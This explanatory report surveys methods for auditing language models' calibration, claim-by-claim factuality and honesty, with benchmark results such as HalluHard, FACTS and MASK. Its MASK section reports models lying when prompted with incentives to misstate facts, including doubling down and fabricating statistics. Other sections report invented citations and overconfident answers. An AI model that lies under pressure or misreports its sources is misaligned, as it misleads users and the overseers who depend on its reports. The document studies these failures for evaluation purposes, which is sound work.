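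Many providers don't release these probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could not obtain them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, they compared token probabilities with stated confidence on PopQA, a test of facts that includes many obscure ones. Token probabilities were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.44 against 0.53 for stated confidence, but they were worse for choosing answers. When Zong and colleagues used each method to pick the 45% of answers most likely to be right, 60.5% of those picked by token probability were wrong, compared with 57.1% of those picked by stated confidence.

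**A number the model states** is the easiest measure of confidence to get and the closest to what users see, but it depends on how the auditor asks. In Zong and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.17 when the prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence, and 0.10 when the prompt also gave the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions and listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. An auditor should therefore use the same prompt for every model.

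**Agreement among repeated answers.** If a model gives the same answer 80 times out of 100, the auditor can treat 80% as its confidence in that answer. On SimpleQA in 2024, OpenAI found that more frequent answers were more often right for every model tested. For o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, whereas all four models overstated their confidence when asked for a number. Collecting a hundred answers per question is expensive, but small samples are imprecise. An answer that appears in seven of ten replies could easily have a true frequency of 50% or 90%. Kalai and colleagues showed that even two answers can be useful by having GPT-5 answer twice and decline if the answers differed.

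**Semantic entropy.** OpenAI compared the answers as strings of characters, so "1911" and "It opened in 1911" would count as different. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by grouping answers that mean the same thing, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

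*H* = −Σ *g* ln *g*

where *g* is the share of answers in each group. If six of ten answers give 1911 as a museum's opening year, three give 1912 and one gives 1921, *H* is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed. The result is not a probability, so the auditor has to use marked answers to work out what accuracy goes with each level of entropy.

Both this method and simple agreement can detect arbitrary guesses, but they miss errors that a model repeats. If the model learned the wrong opening year from a popular web page, all ten answers may give that same wrong year. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard grouping by meaning as a starting point for longer, open-ended answers, for which researchers have not yet agreed on how to define confidence or correctness.

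**Internal signals.** A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's internal numbers. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, just before it answered. The probes accounted for 58% of the variation in the model's adjusted token probabilities and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. Each measure contained information the other lacked, which suggests that each reflects only part of the internal state. The internal state had an AUROC of only 0.59 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.62 for the token probabilities, so access to the internals gave the researchers no advantage in spotting errors in this test.

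Stated confidence is the right measure for an auditor to test if users will see it. A developer who wants to filter answers before users see them can instead try every available confidence method, keep the one with the best AUROC on the relevant questions, and then adjust its percentages to match accuracy.

### Calibration of recent models

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. The available figures therefore come mostly from outside researchers and often cover models that have since been replaced.

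ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered calculations, physical situations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

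| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind the Gemini 2.5 models.

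A low Brier score can come from high accuracy as well as from judging well which answers are likely to be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. Its actual score was 0.040 lower. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by the same method. The volunteer's actual score was 0.103 lower, so this person was much better than the model at telling which answers to doubt. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the calculation shows why ranking calibration by Brier score alone is misleading when accuracy differs.

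The same two leading models look far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives results that Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, published on 18 February 2026.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a root-mean-square error rather than ECE for these figures. This measure squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so in the worked example above the root-mean-square error is 14%, while the ECE is 10%.

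The way the exam was built also makes models look overconfident. Contributors could generally submit a question only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If a test maker keeps only the other 200, the model will have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on the resulting test. Later models that make some of the same mistakes will also look worse than they are. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. According to the encyclopedia article, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's makers partly replicated that finding.

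Results on a proof task fall in between. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when the models filled gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, the calibration error was under 0.01 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A user who acts only on the most confident answers could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's confidence more than Gemini 3.1's, even though the two models have the same ECE.

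A model's calibration varies so much with the questions that no single figure describes it. An auditor should measure calibration on questions like those users will ask.

### Whether models use their confidence when they abstain

A model could have well-calibrated confidence and still ignore it when deciding whether to answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it had to answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times as much influence as the question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

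That threshold applies to one prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o also relied only loosely on its confidence when deciding whether to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. A model with an AUROC of 0.90 that kept its original answers and declined the 56.6% of questions on which it was least confident would have been right on more than 80% of the rest.

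To test whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it, the researchers found a pattern in the internal state of Gemma 3 27B that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence cases. They then added or subtracted this pattern while the model processed new questions. The abstention rate was 66.5% when they lowered confidence the most and 7.0% when they raised it the most. About two-thirds of the effect came from shifts in the probabilities of the answer options and the abstain option. This is good evidence that confidence affects abstention in Gemma, but the researchers could not repeat the experiment on GPT-4o because its internal state is not public.

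In the last stage, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often at higher thresholds, but it was too cautious. When its adjusted confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

Terven and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether training could improve such decisions. They had Qwen3-14B answer short factual questions under a rule equivalent to the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. In the simplest method, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and compared the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". In a more elaborate method, they trained a separate selector on 8,000 marked answers. Both methods gave an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded the threshold. The results are averages over the two thresholds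 on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test.

| | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence, unadjusted | 71.0% | 35.7% | 0.779 | 0.314 |
| Model's own confidence, adjusted | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.779 | 0.189 |
| Trained selector, adjusted | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.852 | 0.154 |

Using 500 other questions to adjust the percentages made the system far more cautious but left AUROC unchanged. The selector improved AUROC, so the system could answer more questions and make fewer mistakes. Training the model itself to abstain, by rewarding it according to the scoring rule, gave inconsistent results across repeated runs.

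The selector did less well on another test, NQ-Open, where it scored slightly below a system that always abstains. The marking may explain some of this, because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A reviewer checked a sample of 150 responses from the two tests and found 40 that were correct but had been marked wrong. Applying those corrections brought the NQ-Open score closer to zero, and the remaining shortfall could be due to chance.

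### What can make a calibration result wrong

**The choice of bins** can hide errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 81% confidence and gets 71 right, then gives 100 with 89% confidence and gets 99 right. If one bin covers 80% to 90%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the two sets of answers go in separate bins, the ECE is 0.10. An auditor should fix the bins before seeing the results and report whether other reasonable bins would change the ECE. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no bins, but splitting it into reliability, resolution and uncertainty usually requires them.

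Small samples make calibrated models look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone will produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.10. With 1,000 answers, it will be about 0.03. To find the right figure for comparison, an auditor can treat each stated confidence as the true probability, simulate the results many times, and compute the ECE each time. Only an observed ECE well above these simulated values is evidence of miscalibration.

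Individual bins need the same care. In the conjecture study, the one failure at 90% is almost no evidence about accuracy at that level of confidence. The three successes out of eight at 80–89% are more informative, because the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 14% to 69%, below the stated confidence of 82.5%.

A model can look calibrated on average while being overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others. If a chatbot states 80% confidence on all medical and legal questions but gets 90% of the medical ones and 70% of the legal ones right, it will look calibrated on an equal mix. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical situations and book wording but slightly underconfident about unknowable facts. Auditors should plot confidence against accuracy separately for each topic or user group that matters, with enough answers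 in each to estimate accuracy.

**A change of topic** can make a confidence adjustment unreliable. Terven and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-14B's confidence on TriviaQA questions and used the same adjustment on NQ-Open. Of the answers that met the 65% confidence threshold, 77% were right on TriviaQA, as intended, but only 37% were right on NQ-Open. Exact-match marking explains some of the gap, but a developer who had tested only TriviaQA would not have expected the drop. An adjustment needs new marked answers whenever the questions change.

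**Words such as "probably"** also make calibration hard to measure, because readers interpret them differently. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the answers it introduces with "probably". The model is underconfident to a reader who takes the word to mean 55% and overconfident to one who takes it to mean 85%. Kumaran and colleagues dealt with this by giving the model ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of ten percentage points. Ordinary chatbot replies come with no such scale, so an auditor can ask a sample of intended readers what probability they take from each reply, then compare their figures with the share of answers that were right. Measuring how people act on displayed confidence requires a separate test.

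## Checking long answers claim by claim against their evidence

A chatbot explaining a point of law or a medical guideline may write several paragraphs that contain mostly true statements and a few false ones. Marking the whole answer right or wrong gives little information about it, so auditors divide it into claims and check each one against evidence.

### The procedure

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and was the most inspiring scientist of her time." An auditor, or more often a model the auditor uses, checks this answer in six steps.

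1. Split the text into claims that each contain one piece of information. Here there are four: Curie's birthplace, her winning a Nobel Prize in 1903, the field of that prize, and her being the most inspiring scientist.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "The prize was in chemistry" becomes "Marie Curie's 1903 Nobel Prize was in chemistry".
3. Set aside claims that no evidence could settle. "Most inspiring" is an opinion, which leaves three claims.
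4. Look for evidence in a supplied document, a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, or web search results.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Curie's 1903 prize was in physics, so the evidence contradicts the third claim and supports the other two.
6. Combine the verdicts. The simplest result is the share of checkable claims that the evidence supports, here two of three, or 67%.

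The score depends on how finely the text is split. If "won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" had counted as one claim, the same answer would have scored one of two, or 50%. An auditor who compares models should therefore split all their answers the same way. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used GPT-5.4 for splitting and verification in all four checking methods it compared, so that differences in the results would come from the methods.

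### FActScore, SAFE and later methods

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into single facts and checks each against a knowledge source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that FActScore's way of extracting facts works only for biographies.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the approach to other subjects in 2024. It rewrites vague references, drops claims it classifies as irrelevant, and has a model run five Google searches for each remaining claim before giving a verdict. Song and colleagues objected that the relevance check also removes many claims that could be verified. Falsehoods in those claims don't affect the score. VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

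SAFE also reads only the short extracts that a search engine returns, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD*. It can reject a true claim because the support is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. FaStFact, a later method, collects longer passages. It also skips the search when the checking model's confidence in its verdict is high enough, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* set this threshold at 99.5%. Skipping searches speeds up checking but lets through any false claim that the model is very confident is true.

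### Whether the source exists, supports the claim and is right

The three checks on a cited claim can give different results. On 3 November 1948, the front page of the Chicago Tribune announced that Thomas Dewey had won the US presidential election, but Harry Truman had won it. The table shows three answers a chatbot might give.

| Claim | Cited source | Does it exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
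|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey won | That front page | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truman won | That front page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Truman won | An invented article | No | No | Yes |

Suppose an answer cites a newspaper that wrongly reported that Dewey beat Truman in the 1948 US presidential election. The claim "Dewey won" would be grounded in the source but false, while "Truman won" with the same citation would be true but ungrounded. A reviewer can check the citation to see whether the source exists and supports the claim, but needs other evidence to find out whether the claim is true.

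Grounding is the right property to test in a tool that summarises contracts, because the tool should report what the contract states even if the contract contains a mistake. A medical chatbot has to pass all three checks.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test checks whether cited sources exist and support the claims attached to them. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an existing collection. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from paper abstracts, half of them from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Experts reviewed all the questions.

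Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question, and a second model playing the user then asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. The first model is prompted to cite a source for its factual claims.

In law, research and medicine, the checking system extracts claims that have a citation. For each one, it searches the web up to five times, opens promising pages and PDFs, and selects roughly 1,500 words of relevant text. GPT-5-mini then judges whether the citation matches a real source and whether that source supports the whole claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" cites a real paper, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

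The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that fail, unlike the rate in AA-Omniscience, which leaves out right answers. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of these three subjects and checked up to five random claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. In programming, they checked all 600 answers for nonexistent packages, installation commands and functions, and the rate is the share of answers with at least one such error.

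| Hallucination rate (%) | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
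| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate, but GPT-5.2's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The average also combines percentages of claims with percentages of whole answers, so the figures for each subject are more informative.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported source failures and content failures separately. Their judge instructions for legal claims, which they describe as similar to those for research, count content as unsupported whenever the source fails. Subtracting the first column (source failures) from the second (content failures) therefore gives roughly the share of claims that cite a real source but misreport it.

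| Share of research claims (%) | Source fails | Content unsupported | Real source, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 45.2 |

With search, both models seldom cited a source that the judge couldn't match. Claude Opus 4.5 also misreported real sources half as often as it did without search, while GPT-5.2 misreported them just as often. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages. Checking only whether the links worked would have missed GPT-5.2's misreporting.

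A rate of 84% does not mean that 84% of the claims were false. The judge rejects a claim if the source supports only part of it, and in one case it rejected a citation because the article ran to page 645 instead of 644. Other rules make the rate too low. The system never checks claims without a citation, and the judge is told not to count a claim as a hallucination if it can't open the source.

Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two postgraduate students on ten research answers containing more than 120 claims. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The judge's verdicts matched their joint verdicts 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The students' work took about ten hours, so most people who use a chatbot's answer to make a decision won't check every citation in it. They would do better to check the claims their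 decision depends on.

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. GPT-5.2 later repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references in its first answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. A test with only one question per conversation would miss these repeated errors. In programming, hallucination rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

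More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at medium effort, and fell to 25.7% at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every level, although it cited more sources as effort increased.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models often abstained when asked about papers or artworks that did not exist, but tended to guess about real, little-known ones. An auditor who tests abstention only with invented items will therefore overestimate how well a model recognises gaps in its knowledge.

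Measured hallucination rates depend as much on the choice of questions as on the checking method. LongFact, the question set that accompanied SAFE, covers topics that are well documented online, so GPT-5 models have reached hallucination rates of about 1% on it without web search. HalluHard deliberately uses obscure material, so its rates do not describe everyday use. The models in the table date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

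### FACTS Grounding

When the user supplies the document, the auditor knows the source exists and only has to check whether it supports the answer. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the supplied text, even when it is relevant.

FACTS Grounding uses 1,719 tasks to test whether a model's responses are supported by a supplied document, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only that document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, mark each response as a whole and fail it if it contains even one ungrounded claim. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

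This rule is much stricter than counting claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, a response with 20 claims has a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% chance of passing.

In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early leader, had scored 83.6%, but different judges graded it, so the lower scores do not show that models have become worse.

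The judges also make many mistakes. The developers compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and the published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| | Wrongly failed, of 252 grounded responses | Wrongly passed, of 68 ungrounded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 69 | 22 |

If these error rates held for the whole test, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% would then mean that about 90% of its responses were grounded, without counting any that the judges disqualified for other reasons. The scores may be good enough to rank models that are far apart, but they don't measure the share of responses that are grounded.

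The judges can disqualify a response for evading the request. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this, but the reply gives no reasons, so it counts as a failure.

### Ten claims and three verdicts

Suppose a woman who weighs 34 kg asks a chatbot how to take paracetamol safely. Before reading the answer, the auditor lists five facts the woman needs: how much she can take per dose, how many doses she can take a day, how long to wait between doses, that other medicines may contain paracetamol, and that an overdose needs medical attention even if she feels well. The chatbot's answer contains ten claims.

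| Claim | Does evidence support it? | Does she need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paracetamol relieves pain | Yes | No |
| 2. It lowers a fever | Yes | No |
| 3. Americans call it acetaminophen | Yes | No |
| 4. Many shops sell it | Yes | No |
| 5. It comes in 500 mg tablets | Yes | No |
| 6. Many people keep it at home | Yes | No |
| 7. Take no more than four doses in 24 hours | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Leave at least four hours between doses | Yes | Yes |
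| 9. Some cold remedies also contain it | Yes | Yes |
| 10. You can take 1,000 mg per dose | No, her limit is 500 mg | Yes |

Evidence supports nine of the ten claims, so by that measure the answer is 90% accurate. It correctly gives only three of the five facts the user needs, so its coverage is 60%. Its worst error would lead her to take twice her safe dose, which is reason enough to reject the whole answer. A developer who saw only the accuracy score might release the chatbot.

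The first six claims are padding. Without them, evidence would support three of four claims, or 75%. Adding ten more like them to the original answer would raise the score to 95%, but the advice would be just as dangerous. Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of random claims from each answer reduces this kind of distortion. Sampling stops long answers from counting for more than short ones, but the expected score stays the same because a random sample contains, on average, the same proportion of padding as the full answer. Auditors can counter padding by scoring the needed facts separately and failing any answer that contains an error likely to cause serious harm.

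### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Leaving out the overdose warning is a failure of broad truthfulness, even though it makes no claim false. Checking the claims in the text cannot find this omission, so the auditor also needs a list of what the answer should have contained. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) explains that VeriFact adds such a list to claim checking by compiling a set of reference facts for each long response.

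Another part of the FACTS suite applies this approach to roughly 1,500 questions about images. Human annotators list the relevant facts for each question and mark some as essential. For example, in a question about what a photographed locomotive is and when it was introduced, the name and year are essential but the colour is not. A response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contains no contradiction.

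| | No contradiction | Covers essential facts | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |

GPT-5 contradicted the facts less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but left out more. GPT-5 would score higher if only false claims counted, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does slightly better when omissions also count.

The automatic judge sets the pass mark at half the essential facts, so an answer can pass with an important one missing. That may be acceptable for a description of a photograph, but for medical or legal advice the auditor should make certain facts compulsory.

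### Bad splits, weak sources and unsettled claims

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that if a splitter alters a false statement about someone's date of birth so that it becomes true, the model gets credit for a fact it never stated. A splitter can also lose the connection between two facts. "The company cut its prices, which doubled its sales" might become "the company cut its prices" and "the company's sales doubled". Both claims could be true even if the price cut didn't cause the increase in sales. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites research finding that splitting a text too finely can harm fact-checking.

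Current models seem to make few outright errors when splitting simple texts into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from. Only one claim misrepresented the response, but another 13 could not be understood alone. Losing one condition, such as "for adults over 50 kg", can matter more than hundreds of accurate splits. An auditor should therefore have people compare a sample of claims with the original text and look especially for missing conditions and qualifications.

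Evidence can be unreliable too. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* cites a study, UFO, which found that verdicts depend on which source the checker is given. Before the test, the auditor should therefore decide which sources take priority, such as official dosing guidance over a health blog, and then recheck a sample of claims against independent sources.

For some claims, the auditor will find no evidence, or will find credible sources that disagree. When the FACTS developers built the answer key for another part of their suite, annotators marked an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the matter was disputed. This caution makes sense for an answer key because the developers can discard doubtful questions, but in an audit the same rule would count unsettled claims as false.

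It is better to count unsettled claims separately and give the result both if all of them are true and if all are false, as with unclear labels in an answer key. Suppose evidence supports 80 of 100 claims, contradicts eight and does not settle the other 12. The share of true claims could be from 80% to 92%. Dropping the 12 gives 80 of 88, or 91%, which is close to the most favourable result. Dropping unsettled claims would also let a model improve its score by replacing claims that evidence contradicts with claims that nobody can check.

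## Testing whether a model says what it believes

If a sales chatbot tells a customer that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when the hat blocks only UVB, the chatbot may be mistaken or dishonest. To find out which, an auditor can ask it about the same hat in a separate conversation, where it isn't trying to make a sale, and compare the two answers.

| Answer to a neutral question | Answer to the customer | What the pair suggests |
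|---|---|---|
| Only UVB | Almost all ultraviolet | Dishonesty |
| Almost all ultraviolet | Almost all ultraviolet | Ignorance |
| Almost all ultraviolet | Only UVB | Dishonesty, although the customer hears the truth |
| Varies from one attempt to the next | Either | No stable belief, so no verdict |

### How MASK works

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on 1,500 examples. The researchers keep 500 of them private to detect models that developers have tuned to the public ones. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

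1. The tester gives the model a prompt that creates a reason to state a falsehood, such as a role writing press statements for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
2. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions approach it indirectly.
3. A model grader reduces each response to a definite answer, such as "above 5%". A response such as "some people say" doesn't count as one.
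4. Software compares the answers. If the neutral answers agree with each other but the answer under pressure differs from them, the model has lied. If the model evades the question under pressure, or its neutral answers conflict, the result is neither honest nor a lie.

Comparing the neutral answers with the truth gives a separate accuracy score. The prompts fall into six types.

| Scenario type | What the model has to do |
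|---|---|
| Known facts | Answer about a widely documented fact in a situation that favours a falsehood |
| Situation-provided facts | Deal with a user after privately receiving facts that its instructions encourage it to misreport |
| Doubling down | Confirm or withdraw a falsehood it has already stated |
| Fabricated statistics | Supply figures where false ones would be useful |
| Continuations | Continue a draft that contains falsehoods |
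| Disinformation | Respond to a request for misinformation |

The testers skip the neutral questions when the prompt itself contains the truth. They exclude opinions, obvious fiction and prompts claiming that "new evidence" supports the falsehood, since that claim might change the model's belief. MASK covers only false statements, so it doesn't count misleading omissions as lies.

### What MASK found

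Ren and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or earlier. The "Neither" column and the share of clear results that were lies are calculated from their figures for honest answers and lies.

| | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as a share of clear results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 78.6% |
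| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 72% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 23.0% |

The official honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. Llama 3.2 1B scored 86.9%, the best in the study, but it answered honestly in only 13.9% of cases. It rarely lied mainly because it rarely produced both a stable belief and a clear statement. An auditor should therefore publish the shares of lies, honest answers, and cases that were neither.

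Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings) but tended to have lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60). This is partly because small models have fewer stable beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples without a stable belief, the correlation between computation and honesty weakened, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that used ten runs per prompt. These results support the claim that larger models were more accurate without being more honest, but they don't show that size makes models lie.

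The ten-run measure counts an example as a lie if the model lies in any run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.6% with one run to 42.1% with ten. If the model had been equally likely to lie on every prompt, with a 26.6% chance on each run, the rate would have reached about 95%. The lies must therefore have been concentrated in particular scenarios, which a developer can investigate.

In a check of 150 examples, human and automated verdicts agreed 86.4% of the time. Gaps of a point or two between models, such as GPT-4o's 44.5% and GPT-4.5's 43.5%, are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

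### A different "honesty" in the Dutch government study

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, August 2026) reports scores for more than 30 models that Dutch public bodies might use. GPT-5 scored 0.76 on factuality, the highest of any model, but only 0.14 on honesty. The factuality score is the average across three multiple-choice tests translated into Dutch. The honesty score is the share of 530 other prompts on which a model acknowledged that it could not or should not answer as asked. Three AI models graded the responses.

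| Why the model should acknowledge a limit | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Its information may be out of date | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| The question has a false premise | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| The user has given too little information | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| The question needs narrow expertise | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The request involves something other than text | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| **Overall** | **0.14** | **0.43** |

The testers did not elicit the models' beliefs, so the 0.14 does not mean that GPT-5 lied in 86% of cases. In one example, Apertus 70B was asked who had been the first female prime minister of the Netherlands. It named Dries van Agt, a man, and then explained that the country had not yet had a woman in that office. The testers marked this as dishonest because the correction came after a wrong answer, but it looks more like confusion than a lie. The measure is closer to the epistemic honesty that Şenol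 and colleagues test than to honesty as defined in MASK.

The study shows that a model can have extensive knowledge and still rarely acknowledge its limits. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o would remain without the expertise category, where no model scored above 0.12, with GPT-5 averaging about 0.18 and GPT-4o about 0.53. Samson and colleagues suggest that recent training may reward confident answers, but they did not test this. They also describe GPT-5 as the least honest model, although their full results list four lower scores, all from smaller models. They turned reasoning off or set it to its minimum, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use.

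### Agreeing with a user's false suggestion

A user who misremembers a film can put mild pressure on a model to state a falsehood. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called HAUNT, which does not need an answer key. For each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels, a model first wrote two true statements and two false ones. It then saw the statements without their labels and marked each as true, false or "I don't know". Finally, a simulated user mentioned the model's own false statements as favourite scenes.

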